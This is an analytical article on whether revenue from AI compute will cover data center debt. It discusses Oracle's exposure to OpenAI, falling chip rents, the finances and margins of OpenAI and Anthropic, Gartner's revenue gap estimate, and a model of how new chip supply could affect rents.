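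The documents that Oracle may have to hand over could matter more, because they might show when OpenAI has to pay, whether it can cancel if a site is late, and how much of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI. The backlog has grown to $664 billion, and Oracle still hasn't disclosed OpenAI's share. If all $300 billion from OpenAI is still included, that share is about 45%.

A second group of investors went further in July 2026, when a pension fund for police and firefighters in Sterling Heights, Michigan, sued in Tennessee over the $25 billion of bonds from February. The Next Web's *Investors sue Oracle, say it hid how shaky the OpenAI deal was* (2026) reports that the fund alleges Oracle knew OpenAI had missed its targets and might be unable to pay. Borrok's ruling does not cover that claim. If it were true, Oracle would have a much bigger problem than a late building, because the October 28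 plan includes no other customer ready to replace OpenAI.

Oracle had not published its results for the quarter ending November 30 by the time of the ruling. They will be the first to include the November fundraising. Investors will also see whether Oracle slowed its spending after the $28 billion quarter, and how much of its cash still comes from customers who pay in advance.

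## Whether the revenue will come

Oracle's plan works only if OpenAI can pay for the compute once the sites open, and the rest of the industry depends on its customers in the same way. Loans can cover the shortfall if customers pay late, but more lending only increases the losses if they will never pay enough to cover the costs.

### Late income and missing income

The owner of the one-gigawatt site from the earlier examples could be temporarily short of cash (a liquidity problem) or have debts it can never repay (a solvency problem). Suppose the owner borrowed the full $50 billion at 8% and the site earns rent for six years. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what that rent is worth on the planned opening date, after electricity costs. Later income counts for less because the owner pays interest while waiting for it.

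| Site | Yearly rent | Value of six years' income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 15 | 65 | 50 |
| Three months late | 15 | 64 | 50 |
| On time, at half the rent | 7.5 | 31 | 50 |

The owner of the late site runs about $3.5 billion short, but a lender who covers the gap should get the money back. An owner who collects only half the rent can't repay the existing debt. A new lender would either lose money too or insist on being repaid first, which would leave less for the existing lenders.

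Rent could fall from $15 billion to about $11.7 billion before the site became insolvent. If the buildings and power equipment, roughly a third of the cost, kept their full value after six years, rent could fall to $9.4 billion. But a neocloud that borrows at 15% needs about $14.1 billion in rent if nothing keeps its value, so a 6% fall would be enough to make it insolvent.

Musk's post describes a site that is behind schedule. A lender deciding whether to help also has to guess what rents will be in 2029. If its guess is too low, it may turn down a sound company.

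### Chollet's case

François Chollet, whose post Musk was answering, offered investors a choice. Either the construction boom is over, AI was a brief craze and demand for compute has peaked, or the fall in AI shares is a rare chance to buy. He gave several reasons for buying, which 东方财富网 and 中新经纬's *马斯克最新警告* (2026) both list:

- Short-term rents for AI chips were still rising, and compute was hard to find.
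- Memory makers had sold nearly all their production through 2029, and shortages could last into the 2030s.
- The compute used to train leading models was doubling about every five months.
- Running models for customers earned margins of 70% to 85%.
- Each new generation of models was creating new uses.

The choice leaves out a third possibility, that demand keeps growing but supply grows faster. Rents would then fall and builders with expensive debt could go bankrupt, even though AI was not a fad.

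### Chip rents

Rents had peaked before Chollet posted. Cailian Press's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (2026) gives figures from Ornn, a company that tracks the prices of actual rental deals. The table shows rents for three Nvidia chips on November 23, two days after Musk's reply.

| Chip | Peak | Fall since the peak | Rent per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, an older chip | November 11 | 16% | $6.53 |
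| B200 | November 8 | 8.8% | $9.07 |
| B300 | Mid-October | 24% | $10.87 |

Chollet was right over a longer period. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August.

Three days after Musk's post, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and now they pay about the same as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

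SemiAnalysis doesn't think demand has weakened. In its view, AI developers and hyperscalers had taken almost all new chips on five-year contracts, so the few deals left in the short-term market gave a distorted price. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, as new supply for 2027 came up for rent:

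- An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies should add more than 600 megawatts, mostly on leases of one to three years.
- SpaceX is building up to 3 GW and plans to offer it on short leases without lining up customers first.
- About 300 megawatts needs new tenants because American export rules forced out foreign ones.

Musk replied that there are now two markets. He said rents for large clusters with fast networks are still rising sharply, and only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without such networks are getting cheaper. He has an interest in customers believing this because he rents out chips himself. But he also said SpaceX urgently wants to rent GB300s that are already running, to serve users of its Grok models, which suggests it doesn't have many to spare.

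Musk's division between small and large clusters doesn't explain everything. 华尔街见闻 also reports that customers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, four times his limit for a small cluster, and bargain over the price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Chollet can no longer cite rising rents as evidence that demand is still growing, but a few weeks of falling rents don't prove that it has peaked.

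### Memory and training

The memory shortage is real. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) links soaring prices for graphics chips to tight supplies of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects the shortage to last for years. He said in an interview covered in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* (张) that memory prices had already risen about fourfold and could double or triple again. The 2029 date is harder to check because the reports of Chollet's post don't name a memory maker as its source.

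Full order books at memory makers are also only indirect evidence that people will pay for AI. Some of those orders come from Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers and reflect what chip makers expect to sell. Expensive memory also makes each site more expensive, so the owner must charge higher rent to break even.

Growth in training compute is weak evidence of future revenue for a similar reason. Doubling every five months means growing about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the fourfold to fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimated in 2024. But training brings in no revenue until customers use the finished model. Until then, developers pay for it from other income or from money that investors can stop providing.

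Patel's own company is better evidence of real demand. SemiAnalysis had about 90 employees and was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025. By the time of the interview it was spending at a rate of $11 million a year, or more than $120,000 per employee. Few companies write as much code and analysis per person, so this can't be typical, but it supports Chollet's point about new uses. Patel said spending dips for a week when a better model arrives, because the model needs fewer steps for the same task, and then jumps as staff find work the old one couldn't do.

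### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half |
| Funds available | $130 billion | $146.6 billion in September |

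OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, at least for a while. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) reports that the company ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. In October, OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

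The $50 billion is a run rate, which takes revenue from a short period and extends it over a year. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates this. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the figure combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products, so it can be too high if usage drops. Two flat months are also not enough to establish a trend, particularly after a quarter of nearly 50% growth and a poorly received model. OpenAI passed 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in early December, and its advertising business has grown to about $3 billion a year.

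OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, $130 billion would last about three years. But investors are already hesitating. OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6, according to 虎嗅网. Its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year, more than its current revenue.

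Anthropic's finances are much stronger. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the $81 billion share sale in November.

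Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recover that spending. Annualized revenue would pass $300 billion by the third quarter of 2027 if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, but would reach only about $100 billion if growth slowed to 10% a quarter.

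### Margins of 70% to 85%

Chollet's figure, which Faisal credited to Musk, is plausible for Anthropic. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo cites an 85% margin from the company's prospectus, presumably before training costs. Patel put the company's gross margin above 70%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before paying for training, research, sales and most salaries.

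| Company and period | Kind of margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Gross, according to Patel | Above 70% |
| Anthropic, second quarter | Gross, PitchBook's estimate | About 44% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | Operating, before stock pay and donation charges | 15% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | Operating, all costs | −3% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | Operating, all costs | About −135% |

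PitchBook (2026) made its estimate before the prospectus was public, from data on Anthropic's compute. It may have counted costs that the higher figures exclude, such as idle chips or answers for free users. If Anthropic's margin was still 85% in the third quarter, serving customers cost about $2.6 billion, and its other expenses were $15 billion.

A high margin is good for an AI developer because the developer could stop training new models and profit from its existing ones, at least until competitors overtook it. It is less encouraging for the data center owners whose chips the developer uses. At a margin of 70% to 85%, only 15 to 30 cents of each dollar users pay goes toward answering them. The rest reaches data center owners only if the developer spends it on training.

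So far, developers have spent more than they have earned. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier at the time. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it earned from all its customers, and investors covered the shortfall.

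### Price wars

Gary Marcus's strongest argument is about competition. In November 2024 he wrote in his newsletter that language models would become a commodity, that price wars would hold down revenue, and that the cost of chips would keep companies from making a profit. Companies that sell nearly the same thing have to cut prices until customers get most of the benefit. AI companies could therefore lose money even if people used their products constantly.

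Marcus has been wrong about revenue so far. Anthropic's has grown about twelvefold in a year. But prices are falling, as he predicted. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers also switch easily. 虎嗅网 puts GPT-6.2's share of spending by developers who build on AI models at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Google and Amazon have released well-received models since GPT-6.2 came out.

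Falling prices can also increase demand. Parekh points out that Anthropic's prices nearly halved between late August and late November while chip rents rose, so customers must have used much more AI or moved to tasks that need more compute. Chip owners benefit as long as usage grows faster than prices fall.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion

Gartner (2026) estimated in October that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. It expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue from businesses and consumers to reach those data centers by then, a shortfall of at least $4.9 trillion. Osmonbekov gives the revenue needed as $8.6 trillion, which seems to be a slip.

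Hong (2026) sets out the assumptions behind both totals in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*. The $8.5 trillion covers announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% yearly return on the money invested. Gartner expects AI capex of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, approaching $2 trillion a year by 2030. For revenue, it assumes that no more than 30% of what customers pay for AI will go toward the underlying equipment. Chollet's margins imply a share of 15% to 30%, so his optimism and Gartner's pessimism both rest partly on equipment getting a small share of what customers pay.

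Hong also reports that AI revenue should reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. Thirty percent of that is only $1.3 trillion, so the $4.4 trillion is probably revenue for 2030 alone, while the $3.6 trillion is the total for several years.

The gap looks larger than it is, because Gartner appears to charge all spending through 2030 against revenue through 2030. A site that opens in December 2030 would have a month to pay for itself. A fairer test charges only for the part of the equipment that has worn out. Suppose capex rises from $500 billion in 2025 to $1.9 trillion in 2030 and everything lasts six years. In trillions of dollars, owners would then need:

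| Cost through 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment worn out by then | 3.0 |
| 12% return on the value of the rest | 1.5 |
| Electricity | 0.3 |
| Total | 4.8 |

This reduces the gap from $4.9 trillion to about $1.2 trillion. Owners would still need a third more revenue than Gartner forecasts and would have to find customers after 2030 for $4.5 trillion of remaining equipment. The gap could be smaller if developers keep spending investors' money on training, or if Gartner's revenue forecast leaves out gains such as better advertising at Meta. Gartner's warning that owners may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion by 2030 assumes spending continues at the current pace, but builders can cut back.

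Current revenue also looks small compared with the spending. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the sites that $1 trillion buys would have to bring in about $300 billion a year in rent. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $118 billion a year in revenue from their own customers. Hyperscalers and other companies will use much of that capacity, but the two developers account for a large share of the long-term contracts.

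### Rents after the late sites open

High compute rents in 2026 are weak evidence about rents in 2028, because they are partly caused by construction delays. When a data center opens late, its customers have to look for compute elsewhere, which raises the price of capacity that is already running. Once the delayed data centers open, supply increases and those customers leave the short-term market.

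Anthropic has announced that it plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that capacity becomes available. The 50,000 H200s it gave up may be an early example of this.

A great deal of supply is coming. JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, after 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh. The number shipped since the start of 2025 would therefore rise by 88% in one year. The effect on rents depends on how much demand grows and how strongly customers respond to price:

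*new rent ÷ old rent = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/e)*

Here growth in demand means how many times as much compute customers would want at the old rent, and *e* is the percentage by which they increase their use when rents fall by 1%. If supply grows 1.88 times and demand 1.6 times, rents fall by 15% when *e* is 1 and by 28% when it is 0.5. A 28% fall would bankrupt a site that can survive a drop of at most 22%. If demand also grows 1.88 times, rents don't fall at all. Delays would spread the new supply over a longer period, which would soften the fall but also delay owners' income.

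Prices in long-term contracts are better evidence, because customers pay them for years. They are also much lower, at about $15 billion a year per gigawatt instead of $40 billion, or $75 billion over five years. On price alone, an owner who could earn $40 billion in the first year from short-term customers would accept this only if it expected to earn less than $9 billion a year over the next four. Owners have other reasons to accept less, since lenders want guaranteed income and few owners could rent out a whole gigawatt at the short-term price. They probably don't expect rents to fall quite that far, but they clearly don't expect today's rents to last.

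A long contract protects the owner from falling rents only if the customer can keep paying. SpaceX has little such protection, because either side can end its contracts with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice. Nvidia backs some of the other contracts. Its guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers totaled up to $164.5 billion in July, according to Parekh's October article on the company, so part of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on its own promises.

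Most of the rest depends on AI developers, whose customers are free to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic has to pay for its compute even if demand slows. A fall in AI spending would both lower rents and weaken the developers, so an owner could lose its tenant just when new tenants were offering much less.
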